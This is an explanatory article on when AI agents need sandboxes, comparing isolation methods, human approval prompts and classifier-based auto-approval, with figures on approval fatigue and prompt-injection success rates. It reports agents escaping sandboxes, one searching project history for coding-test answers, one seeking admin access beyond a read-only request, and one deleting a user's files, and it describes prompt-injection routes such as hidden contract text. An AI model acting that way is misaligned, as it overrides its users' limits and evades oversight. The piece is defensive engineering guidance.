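# Sandboxes for stateful AI agents: when one is needed and what it should isolate

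## Stateful agents and sandboxes: the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before it chooses again. Agents now write and run programs, edit documents and call online services. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change, contact and consume. Engineers used sandboxes long before language models, for instance to run small programs downloaded by web pages. They use them for agents for much the same reason, since the commands come from a source that nobody fully trusts and often nobody has read them beforehand.

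Many agents are also stateful, which means that their files, processes or notes outlast a single reply and affect later work. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) distinguish persistent state, such as an agent's settings and credentials, from ephemeral state, such as tool outputs and logs, which the software could delete once a task ends. Ephemeral state can become persistent. If an agent copies a tool's output into its long-term notes, that output, including any errors, can affect later tasks.

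### A contract-review agent

Suppose a company's lawyers want to know which of its supplier contracts renew automatically. They give an agent access to a folder of contracts. The agent runs scripts on them, writes a report and shows it as a web page, then waits two days for a lawyer's comments before resuming. The parts of this example are ordinary. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, includes a mounted "data room" of documents, a report preview and a pause for human review among its reasons for using a sandbox.

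The host is the machine and operating system that the sandbox runs on. The workspace is the directory of files that the agent is meant to work on. The contracts are in the company's document store, and a mount makes that store appear as a folder in the sandbox's file system. To show the report, the agent needs an exposed port, a network entry point that lets something outside the sandbox reach a program running inside it.

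The two-day wait makes snapshots and rollback relevant. A snapshot is a saved copy of files, and sometimes of memory and running processes, from which a sandbox can restart. Rollback means returning the agent or its environment to an earlier saved state. The lawyer might want this after discovering that the agent misread the renewal clause on the first day and based the rest of its work on that mistake.

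### One cycle of its work

The harness sits between the model and the sandbox. It is the program that runs the loop, calls the model, routes tool calls and records approvals. A tool call is a structured request for an available operation, such as reading a file or running a shell command. Pirch and colleagues write the whole cycle as a short algorithm that applies to the contract agent with little change.

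The harness first assembles a list of messages: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes from earlier sessions and the lawyers' request. It sends the list to the model. The model returns text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a command to run a search script over the contracts. No file has changed yet, because the model has only produced text. The harness parses that text, checks whether the command needs someone's approval and passes it to the sandbox, which runs the script. The script opens the contracts, writes the renewal clauses to a table in the workspace and prints a line such as "37 clauses found". The harness adds that line to the message list and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

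The interface between harness and sandbox can be very simple. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the harness sends the sandbox a tool name and an input and gets back a string of text. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can retry in a new sandbox. The harness in that service runs outside the sandbox, though other designs put it inside.

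Each action can leave changes on disk, in memory and in the outside world.

| What the agent does | On disk | In memory | In the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the search script | A new table in the workspace | The script's process starts and ends; the message list grows | Nothing, if the script opens no connection |
| Writes the report | A report file | The message list grows | Nothing |
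| Starts the web preview | Perhaps a log file | A web server keeps running | A page that a reviewer's browser can open |
| Waits two days | Files survive if the sandbox stays up or something saves them | The server survives only if the sandbox keeps running or the snapshot includes processes | The lawyer comments; colleagues may edit the contracts |

Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. A saved copy can restore a file, and restarting a program replaces a lost process, but nobody can reliably recall a message once a stranger has received it. The mounted contracts look like files on the sandbox's own disk, but if the mount allows writing, a script that deletes one deletes the company's original. OpenAI's snapshots leave out mounted remote storage, so restoring a snapshot would not bring the contract back.

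### What makes something a sandbox

The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects several official definitions that agree on the essential point. One describes a controlled environment that keeps software from every system resource "except those for which the software is authorized". Vendors tend to describe what a sandbox contains. OpenAI's guide lists a file system, a shell, installed packages, ports and snapshots, as well as isolation and controlled access to external systems. The first five items describe what an agent can do in the sandbox, while the sandbox's security depends on isolation and controlled access.

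The difference matters when the company wants to stop contract text from leaving over the network. Giving the agent its own workspace is not enough, because a workspace is only a place for files. A script that starts there can still open a network connection, or a file in another directory, unless something prevents it. OpenAI's guide treats workspaces and isolation as separable. Its simplest option creates a temporary workspace on the developer's own machine, and it recommends Docker, a widely used container system, to developers who want container isolation locally.

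Next, the company could write the rule into the agent's instructions. Pirch and colleagues point out that instructions only guide what the model produces, so later text in the same conversation can override them. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, says that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

A permission prompt lets a person decide whether an agent may take an action. In Claude Code, the prompt shows a short description and the exact command. If the lawyer approves, the command runs, and the prompt does not limit what the command does next. The user can also save an answer as a rule for similar commands, and the harness then enforces it. But these rules match the text of a command, and the same program can be run with different text. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule refusing certain commands is not a security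 boundary around the program, and refers readers to sandboxing for that.

With a sandbox, the company switches off network access for everything inside, so the script's attempt to connect fails regardless of what the instructions said or who approved it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands run by its coding agent, Codex, have no network access by default and can write only within the workspace. Approval prompts are still useful when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundary, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it.

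### Every relevant effect must pass through it

Pirch and colleagues write that "sandboxing is only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", meaning that each effect must pass through a point where the sandbox can refuse it. Product descriptions easily obscure this condition. Suppose the contract agent's scripts have no network access, but the harness also offers an email tool that runs elsewhere. The agent can then email a contract as an attachment, and the sandbox cannot stop it. Printed output is also outside the sandbox's control, because it goes to the harness and then to the model, which may run on another company's servers.

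Products differ in which of an agent's actions they sandbox, so saying that an agent "has a sandbox" doesn't specify what is covered. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and any programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files rely on permission rules instead, and when the agent operates a screen, it uses the person's actual desktop. Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap in IronClaw, an open-source agent that isolates tools when it calls them directly but not when it calls them through a separate tool server. NemoClaw, which they also studied, starts the entire agent inside a sandbox, which they judge removes most of the concern.

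System calls are a natural place to check what running code does. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use the disk, memory or network hardware that the kernel controls. Krzyzanowski (2020) points out in *Application Sandboxing*, a set of lecture notes, that a program must use system calls for everything except computation. A script that cannot make forbidden calls, directly or through another program, can therefore run any computation without affecting anything it should not.

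Isolation methods fall into three families according to where the boundary lies. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) drew this division for Amazon's cloud services, and *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) applies it to coding agents. With a shared kernel, as in containers, the code calls the host's own kernel, which restricts what each group of programs can see and request. With a separate kernel, as in virtual machines, the code has its own kernel, and hardware features and a supervising program limit what that kernel can reach on the host. With a language runtime, such as the Java Virtual Machine, the runtime executes the code and blocks operations outside its rules. When the kernel is shared, a single flaw in it can be enough for the code to escape (*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026).

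### Two sides to protect

A sandbox has to protect the host from the code inside it. A script might install malware or delete files unrelated to contracts. Prasakis calls the boundary between the sandbox and the host the south boundary, and treats the threat there as coming only from the sandbox.

It also has to control what crosses the network, which Prasakis calls the north boundary, to protect the contracts from disclosure and outsiders from the agent. As an example of the risk to outsiders, Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The network can also endanger the agent. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and the usual control on it is an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions with everything else refused.

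The concern with disclosure is much older than agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. The contract company is in nearly the same position. Its scripts have to read the contracts to do their job, so the company must protect the contracts by controlling where the text can go afterwards.

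Strength on one side does not make up for weakness on the other. A virtual machine with unrestricted internet access may protect the host well and still allow every contract to leak. The two sides also depend on each other. According to Anthropic's documentation, without network limits a compromised agent could send out secret keys that it can read, and without file limits it could tamper with the system to gain network access.

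### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by source. The first is user misuse, which can be malicious or careless, as when someone tells an agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. A lawyer who asks the contract agent to "tidy up" a writable folder, for example, could lose original files.

Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to get better at finding methods that nobody thought to forbid.

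External attackers are the remaining source. They may attack the surrounding software in conventional ways or use prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads as data but that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. In Anthropic's example, a poisoned README (the introductory file of a software project) reaches the model through a connector that has passed a malware check. A supplier could do the same to the contract agent by putting an instruction in small white type on page 40.

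These causes are hard to tell apart while an agent is working, and they can combine. In one of Anthropic's internal exercises, a researcher's phishing email persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code, so the attack arrived as an ordinary request from a legitimate user. A defence that had to identify the cause first would work poorly against such an attack. A sandbox checks only what the code tries to do, so it blocks a forbidden connection whether the cause is a careless lawyer, a misbehaving model or a hostile supplier. Anthropic notes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can extract them from it, whatever the cause. Prasakis likewise treats the agent as hostile from the start and calls the reason "immaterial".

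A sandbox applies the same limits whatever the cause of an action, so it cannot distinguish a good use of a permitted action from a bad one. It can only reduce the possible damage, meaning the most harm an agent's actions could do if they went wrong. Anthropic and many others call this the "blast radius". Suppose the company mounts the contracts read-only, blocks all egress and keeps credentials out of the sandbox. Until the preview opens, a script that does not break the sandbox itself can still ruin the workspace, use up its share of computing time, or put a false renewal date in the report, which the lawyer then has to catch.

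## When an agent needs a sandbox

Developers give an agent a sandbox for two reasons. The agent cannot do its task without somewhere to keep files and run programs, or its actions could reach things that the task does not need. Both reasons apply to the contract agent. It needs a place to run its search scripts and build its report, and the company does not want those scripts to reach the payroll records on the same machine.

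Published guidance often fails to distinguish an agent's need for a workspace from the need for protection. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced sandbox support in the company's toolkit for building agents. According to the announcement, many agents need somewhere to edit files, add packages, run programs and "use tools safely". The word "safely" refers to protection, while the rest of the sentence describes a workspace. A developer who needs only a workspace can choose the most convenient one, but if protection is also needed, the developer has to check what the sandbox blocks.

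### The functional reason

The test in OpenAI's developer guide is functional. OpenAI advises using a sandbox when the answer depends on work done in a workspace, and not only on reasoning over the text in the prompt. It lists six signs:

- The task needs a directory of documents.
- The agent should write files that an application can inspect later.
- The work needs commands, packages or scripts.
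- The output includes things like tables, screenshots or a website.
- People outside the sandbox need to open a running service, such as a preview of a report.
- The agent stops for a person's review and later carries on with the same files.

The contract agent shows all six. None of them concerns harm, so by this list the agent would need a sandbox whether its folder held confidential contracts or public-domain poems.

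OpenAI also describes when a sandbox is unnecessary. If a workflow needs only a short reply and no lasting workspace, the developer can call the model directly. If the agent needs a shell only occasionally, OpenAI suggests starting with its hosted shell tool, which runs commands in a container OpenAI provides. For example, a lawyer who pastes in one clause and asks when notice is due needs only the model. If she pastes in forty start dates and wants the notice deadline for each, a single shell command can work them out.

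Developers who follow the advice about the shell tool avoid managing a sandbox, but their commands still run in one. The tool's containers, which OpenAI hosts, have no outbound network access by default. To allow it, an administrator has to set up an allowlist and the developer has to enable access in the request. According to OpenAI's description of the tool, commands also run without administrator rights.

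OpenAI's list leaves out another functional reason to use a sandbox. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, points out that a sandbox makes results easier to reproduce. The harness can repeat a command with the same packages and settings, so a failure is less likely to come from a change in the machine. If the contract agent finds 37 renewal clauses on Monday and 35 on Wednesday, the lawyers will want to know whether the contracts changed or someone upgraded the software that reads PDFs.

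The *Sandbox* guide from Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications, gives a shorter list of four uses. Three are functional: running shell commands, building or testing code, and working on the same files over several turns of a conversation. The fourth, running untrusted or model-generated code away from the agent's own storage and credentials, is protective. Cloudflare puts each sandbox in a separate virtual machine, which cannot read the agent's storage or environment variables (named settings that often hold passwords) and has no internet access unless the developer allows it.

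Cloudflare's guide also warns that everyone who talks to the same agent instance shares its sandbox. It recommends giving each user their own instance when users' files must be kept separate. If the company's legal and sales departments shared a contract agent instance, a script written for a salesperson could open a lawyer's files without escaping the sandbox.

### A workspace with little isolation

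OpenAI's toolkit shows that a sandbox can be a useful workspace even when it offers weaker protection. Its simplest option, Unix-local, is a temporary workspace on the developer's own machine. OpenAI's *Concepts* says Unix-local isolates the agent's work less strongly than Docker or a hosted service, but OpenAI's *Sandbox clients* recommends it for speed and simplicity during development.

Unix-local restricts the set-up and the built-in tools. The starting files a developer lists must be placed inside the workspace, and copying in a folder from an unrelated part of the machine requires an explicit grant. The file-editing tool takes paths relative to the workspace. But shell commands run as programs on the host, and *Sandbox clients* mentions no limit on what they can read elsewhere on the disk or contact over the network. A developer should therefore assume that a shell command can do whatever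 the developer's own account can do, unless a test shows otherwise.

Unix-local can supply everything on OpenAI's functional list, including ports and snapshots, without providing most of the protection a sandbox should. Another toolkit, Strands Agents, is more explicit about this lack of protection. Its *strands.sandbox.not_a_sandbox_local_environment* page documents NotASandboxLocalEnvironment, which runs commands on the host with no isolation and with the full privileges of the host process. The page calls the name "deliberately blunt", but a Strands agent uses this component whenever the developer has not configured a sandbox.

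Unix-local is a reasonable choice for harmless material. The code example in OpenAI's announcement uses it for an agent that answers questions about a "data room" containing only a small table of figures that the developer typed in. In the same announcement, OpenAI tells developers to assume that attackers will attempt prompt injection and data theft. A developer who kept the example's workspace but replaced the table with supplier contracts would face a very different risk, because outsiders wrote the contracts.

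### The protective argument

The protective case for a sandbox rests on four premises:

1. The agent can cause effects, directly or through programs that it runs.
2. Some of those effects will be unintended.
3. They can reach something valuable.
4. No cheaper measure would bound them.

Even if all four are true, a sandbox helps only with effects that pass through it.

An agent causes effects because its harness turns the model's text into actions. Text changes nothing by itself, so a system in which no software acts on the model's text, such as a plain chat assistant, does not cause such effects.

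Even if disasters are rare and nearly all of an agent's commands are routine, a single command can do serious damage. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes one case. In October 2025 the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a deletion command starting from the top of his file system. It destroyed every file that his account owned, although he had not switched off the permission checks. A sandbox that exposed only his project folder would have limited the loss to that folder. Docker sells sandboxes and chose the story because it was alarming, so the story is not evidence of how often such losses happen.

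An agent can need a sandbox even if it rarely runs a destructive command. Suppose it runs 200 commands on each of 250 working days, or 50,000 in a year, and one command in 100,000 is badly destructive. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such command in the year is about 39 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a low error rate per command can still add up to a substantial risk over a year. The rate of honest mistakes is also a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, since an attacker who finds text that makes the agent misbehave can use it repeatedly. The next section discusses whether better models could make the risk small enough.

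An agent on a newly rented virtual machine can't damage anything valuable if the machine holds only copies of public documents and has no credentials or network access. The developer could delete the machine and lose very little. It already serves as the sandbox, so a second one inside it would add little. Network access changes this even on an empty machine, because the agent's mistakes can then reach other people's systems.

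The claim most likely to be false is that nothing simpler would work. If the contract agent only had to look up contracts, the developer could give it a single function that takes a contract number and returns the text. The agent then couldn't delete files or open network connections, and it would be more tightly restricted than by any sandbox around a general shell. This works whenever the developer can list the necessary actions in advance, but not when the agent has to write its own scripts, because a script can combine the shell's abilities in ways nobody listed.

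Other simple measures cover only part of the damage. Backups can restore a deleted contract but can't undo a leak. In Wolak's case, ordinary user account permissions prevented the deletion of system files he did not own, but they could not protect his own files because the agent was running under his account. A separate account with access to only one folder would have protected his files much better, and it would have been a simple sandbox.

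Fu and colleagues sort an agent's actions into three permission tiers, which a harness can use to apply much of this argument.

| Tier | Examples of what it allows |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Browsing a code repository, searching, analysing logs |
| Sandbox-edit | Changing files, running tests and installing temporary packages in an isolated workspace |
| Full-access | Using the network or credentials, deploying software, destructive file operations |

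Full-access actions would require human approval because their consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. Isolation is most useful in the sandbox-edit tier, where the agent can try things freely because its failures stay in the workspace.

The tiers work less well when the kind of action is a poor guide to what it can affect. Reading a public code repository is low-risk, but reading confidential contracts is risky if the agent can also send text out. Deleting a scratch file in an isolated workspace hardly matters, whereas deleting a file from a writable mount may destroy the company's original. A developer who adopts the tiers still has to check what each action can affect.

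### Hard cases

A text-only assistant that summarises a pasted contract does not need a sandbox, because it has no tools and so cannot act on anything. The company may still worry about sending the contract's text to the model's provider, but a sandbox would not address that concern.

An agent that never runs code and only calls remote services, such as one that reads a mailbox and updates a supplier database, can still do serious harm by deleting records or writing to the wrong supplier. A sandbox on the company's machine would block none of this, because the effects take place on other companies' servers. The company can instead limit the permissions of the agent's accounts and require approval for dangerous calls. OpenAI's Codex, for example, always asks for approval when a connected tool's action is marked as destructive, even when no shell command runs. This safeguard depends on the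 tool's developer having marked the action. If the agent starts writing scripts that call those services, a sandbox becomes useful because it can limit which services the scripts can contact.

A single call to a hosted shell is an easier case because the provider already isolates the container, which holds only what the application sent to it. Microsoft offers a similar tool, also without outbound network access or administrator rights. Several calls are harder to isolate from each other because Microsoft's containers keep their files between requests while they are active. Microsoft's example sets a container to expire after 20 idle minutes. If an application reused that container for another client before it expired, the second client's scripts could read the first client's files. A developer who reuses hosted containers therefore has to decide who shares them, as with any other sandbox.

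Even an agent with read-only access to confidential files can disclose their contents if it has some way to send them. If the agent has a single search function and replies only to the lawyer who asked, access checks on that function may be enough. If it answers by running scripts over a mounted folder, it needs a sandbox that limits both what the scripts can read and where they can connect.

Some sandboxes limit only one of these. Helix, an open-source agent project, documents a macOS sandbox that restricts writing and network access but not reading. A command inside it can open any file the user can open, including stored keys. The command cannot upload what it finds while the network is off, but it can print the contents, and the harness will then pass that output to the model. This sandbox would poorly suit an agent that should see one client's contracts but not another's.

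A coding agent on a laptop has the clearest need because all four premises hold. It runs commands that nobody can list in advance, on a machine that also holds private files and saved passwords, while reading code and documentation by strangers. A sandbox still leaves the project itself exposed, since the agent has to change it. Docker's *Workspace trust* points out that changes in a directly mounted workspace appear on the host immediately and can include build files and other configuration. Docker advises developers to review the changes as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger before trusting them on the host.

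The last case is an agent on a disposable machine that holds production credentials, meaning keys to the systems that a business depends on. A key to the customer database puts the whole database at risk, and deleting the machine does not undo what someone has already done with the key. OpenAI warns that in its hosted agent sandboxes, code written by the agent can read the values that a developer places in the environment. Unlike the containers for the hosted shell tool, these sandboxes also allow outbound connections by default, so the code can send a secret from the environment anywhere.

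The agent needs isolation in this case, but its current boundary protects the provider's host and leaves the customer's database open. OpenAI recommends keeping the real secrets in a vault outside the sandbox so that code can't copy them. An agent can still misuse access it was properly granted.

### What a sandbox costs

Start-up time is the easiest drawback of a sandbox to measure. OpenShrimp's *macOS Sandbox*, which compares the options in one agent project, lists a start-up time of about 13 seconds for a virtual machine and none for a sandbox built on macOS's own controls, though the latter does not isolate the network. wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures* reports that the small virtual machines in Deno's hosted service start in less than a second. They run for at most 30 minutes, so the contract agent would have to save its work before the two-day wait. A 13-second start would hardly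 matter to that agent, but it would be annoying before every chat reply.

The time people spend on a sandbox is harder to measure, and the best evidence here is a small survey. Prasakis ran it in 2026 before building SideKernel, a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Of 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Among these, 26 (38.2 per cent) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one.

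He recruited the respondents through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech, where he was studying. A third of the agent users worked in security. He treats the results as anecdotal and suspects that, because his sample was unusually aware of security, the real share of sandbox users is much lower. That is plausible, but the survey's wording may also have made the figure too low. Of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox, 7 gave as a reason that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all 7 had it switched on, the share would rise to 33 out of 68, or just under half.

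Thirty-three people had used a sandbox at some point, and they could name several difficulties.

| Difficulty | People naming it, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Setting up tools, settings and logins from scratch | 8 |
| Getting ports and networking to work | 8 |
| Sharing files with the host | 7 |
| Installing the sandbox | 5 |
| Managing several sandboxes | 5 |
| Slowness | 4 |
| Crashes or faults | 3 |

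Most of these difficulties fall on the person, and comparatively few people complained about speed. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, but 6 of the 7 former users said that the security benefit was not worth the effort. That group is tiny, but its members could compare working with and without a sandbox.

The people who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons, and could choose more than one. Of these 35 people, 21 had never considered it, 11 did not know of any good options, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. So agents that come with a sandbox switched on might matter more for this group than sandboxes that are easier to operate.

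Making a sandbox easier to use can also weaken it. SideKernel automatically mounts the folder from which the user starts it, with write permission, and makes any port that opens inside the sandbox available on the host. This addresses two of the most common complaints, but Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the folder, and that a malicious agent could expose a harmful service to the host. OpenShrimp saves the user effort by automatically approving shell commands once a sandbox is on. With its macOS sandbox option, this removes a check on commands that send files out, and the sandbox doesn't limit network access.

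Whether a sandbox is worthwhile depends largely on how often the developer will use it and what the agent can reach. Much of the set-up is done only once, but the risk recurs with every run. The company's contract agent will run for months over confidential files that outsiders wrote, so a few days of preparation is easy to justify. Someone who wants to sort a folder of public documents once could reasonably use a hosted shell, or copy the folder and accept the risk to it.

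### What each ability requires

Each ability of an agent in a sandbox needs its own protection. OpenAI advises mounting only the inputs the agent should use and keeping secrets out of saved state. Its toolkit can also make a mount read-only and restrict a container to the ports the developer has declared. Cloudflare's example sets a 60-second limit that covers a command and every process it starts, because those processes could easily outlast a limit on the first process alone.

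| Ability | What the task needs | What the sandbox must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and editing files | A workspace that lasts as long as the work | Code inside cannot read or change files outside the workspace, apart from those the developer has granted |
| Running commands | A shell and the necessary packages | Every program that a command starts has the same limits on files, network, time and memory |
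| Using mounted storage | The contracts appear as files | The mount covers only the folder for this task, is read-only unless the agent must write there, and does not reveal the storage credentials to scripts |
| Serving a page from a port | The reviewer's browser can reach the report | Only the chosen port is open, and only the intended reviewers can use it |
| Pausing and resuming | Saved files, and sometimes saved processes | The saved state contains no secrets, outsiders cannot read or alter it, and the original limits apply again when work resumes |

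## Whether approval prompts or safer models can replace a sandbox

Setting up these controls takes work, so developers commonly ask a person to approve each risky action instead, or rely on a well-trained model, often with a second model checking its actions. Both alternatives make a harmful action less likely to run, but neither changes what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic treats the chance of a failure and the damage it could do as separate parts of the risk, and argues that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance while the possible damage has grown with agents' abilities and access.

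### The case for asking a person

A person who understands a command can judge whether it suits the task, which a sandbox cannot do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an internal example. An employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A sandbox that allowed connections to the cloud service would have allowed this one too. An automatic check stopped the attempt, but an attentive engineer could also have noticed the mismatch.

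Many developers report judging requests this way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3 per cent said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. Claude Code originally depended on this judgement. It read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that most users were developers who could evaluate such requests.

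### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to object when asked about the overall approach.

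Anthropic measured attention more directly in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. But that doesn't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout.

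In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of respondents said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. Respondents were describing their own habits, so they were probably less careful than they reported.

Even careful reading doesn't help much if a prompt doesn't show the effect of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a short command that runs a script also approves everything in the script.

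Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets any Python script through, whatever it does.

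A sandbox can make human approval more workable by reducing the number of prompts people must answer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that adding an operating-system sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The figure does not show how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

### Models that approve actions

The other substitute is a classifier, here a second model that decides whether each action may run. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that a sandbox is safe but needs a lot of maintenance, because someone must configure each new ability, and that tasks that need the network or the host break the isolation. It argues that a classifier needs less configuration and also works where no boundary exists,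 such as when an agent changes records in a remote service.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check. For most other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it checks it again with more reasoning. The first stage alone would block 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, but the two stages together blocked about 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can usually find another way to continue.

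The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot get an action approved by arguing for it. It also does not read the results of tool calls, where a prompt injection would usually appear.

Estimates of how much these classifiers miss vary widely with the test. Anthropic and OpenAI published results for their own products, and Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. An action is "overeager" if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

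| Classifier | Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, tested by Ji and colleagues | Actions that exceeded the user's intent in deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 81% |
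| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | 0.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite that work's history.

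Ji and colleagues designed their tasks to make this judgement difficult, and they attribute the gap between 81 and 17 per cent to the different workload. The higher figure is also partly due to edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks and which made up 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something. A sandbox would also allow many of those edits.

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw, compared with 13.6 per cent for the testers themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier improves on constant prompts, but he points to the 11 per cent that it did not block and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He would also limit the data and tools that agents can reach. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of defence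 inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on how many agents are running. In the invented example from the previous section, an agent had a 39 per cent chance of running a badly destructive command in a year. If a classifier stopped 83 per cent of such commands, the chance would fall to about 8 per cent. One developer might accept that, but a company with 1,000 such agents should expect about 85 destructive commands a year.

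### Attacks that can be repeated

Training has also made models much harder to manipulate. Anthropic reports that about 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on Agent Red Teaming, a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. After 100 attempts, in which the attacker could learn from earlier failures, the success rate was 5 to 6 per cent.

If *n* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 attempts at 0.1 per cent, this gives about 9.5 per cent. The measured figure is lower, although the attacker could adapt. Rounding could explain the difference, because a single-attempt rate of 0.057 per cent rounds to 0.1 per cent and gives about 5.5 per cent after 100 attempts. The attempts may also not be independent, since a model that resists an attack once will often resist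 similar ones.

A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if the attacker can make few attempts. At 0.1 per cent per independent attempt, an attacker needs 693 attempts for a 50 per cent chance of success. A supplier could hide instructions in every contract and amendment it sends, and a criminal could send one document to hundreds of companies. Auto mode limits retries by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but an attacker can still send another document the next week.

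Newer models do better still. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three newer Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review, 5.83 per cent succeeded, though OpenAI has since updated that feature.

The attackers had optimised their text against the older Opus 4.7, so the test does not show what they could achieve by adapting to the newer models. The ten runs of each scenario also repeat the same attack. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 per cent.

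Repeating an attack helps less against a sandbox, because a sandbox that correctly blocks a connection blocks it every time. An attacker has to find a flaw in the sandbox or a permitted route around it. A flaw may keep working until someone repairs it, so a sandbox needs careful testing too.

### Harmful requests from the user

Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, described earlier, shows a different weakness in model-level defences. Claude completed the harmful request in 24 of 25 runs of the malicious prompt, and secret credentials left the machine.

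Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user, so there was nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. An approval prompt would probably not have helped much either, because it would have gone to the employee the email had already deceived.

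Anthropic has since tried to narrow this gap by adding to auto mode a category of actions, including sending secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should refuse even when the user asks for them. The classifier still has to recognise such an action, whereas limits on file access and outbound network traffic don't depend on that recognition.

### Developers and office workers

Anthropic recommends matching the strength of isolation to how well the user can oversee the agent. Developers can often read a shell command and understand what it would delete, so Claude Code lets them approve exceptions to its sandbox. Most users of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, cannot do this. Anthropic therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that exposes only the folders the user has chosen, and argues that administrators should set a boundary that is always on. It also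 considers it a failure if isolation gets in experts' way too much.

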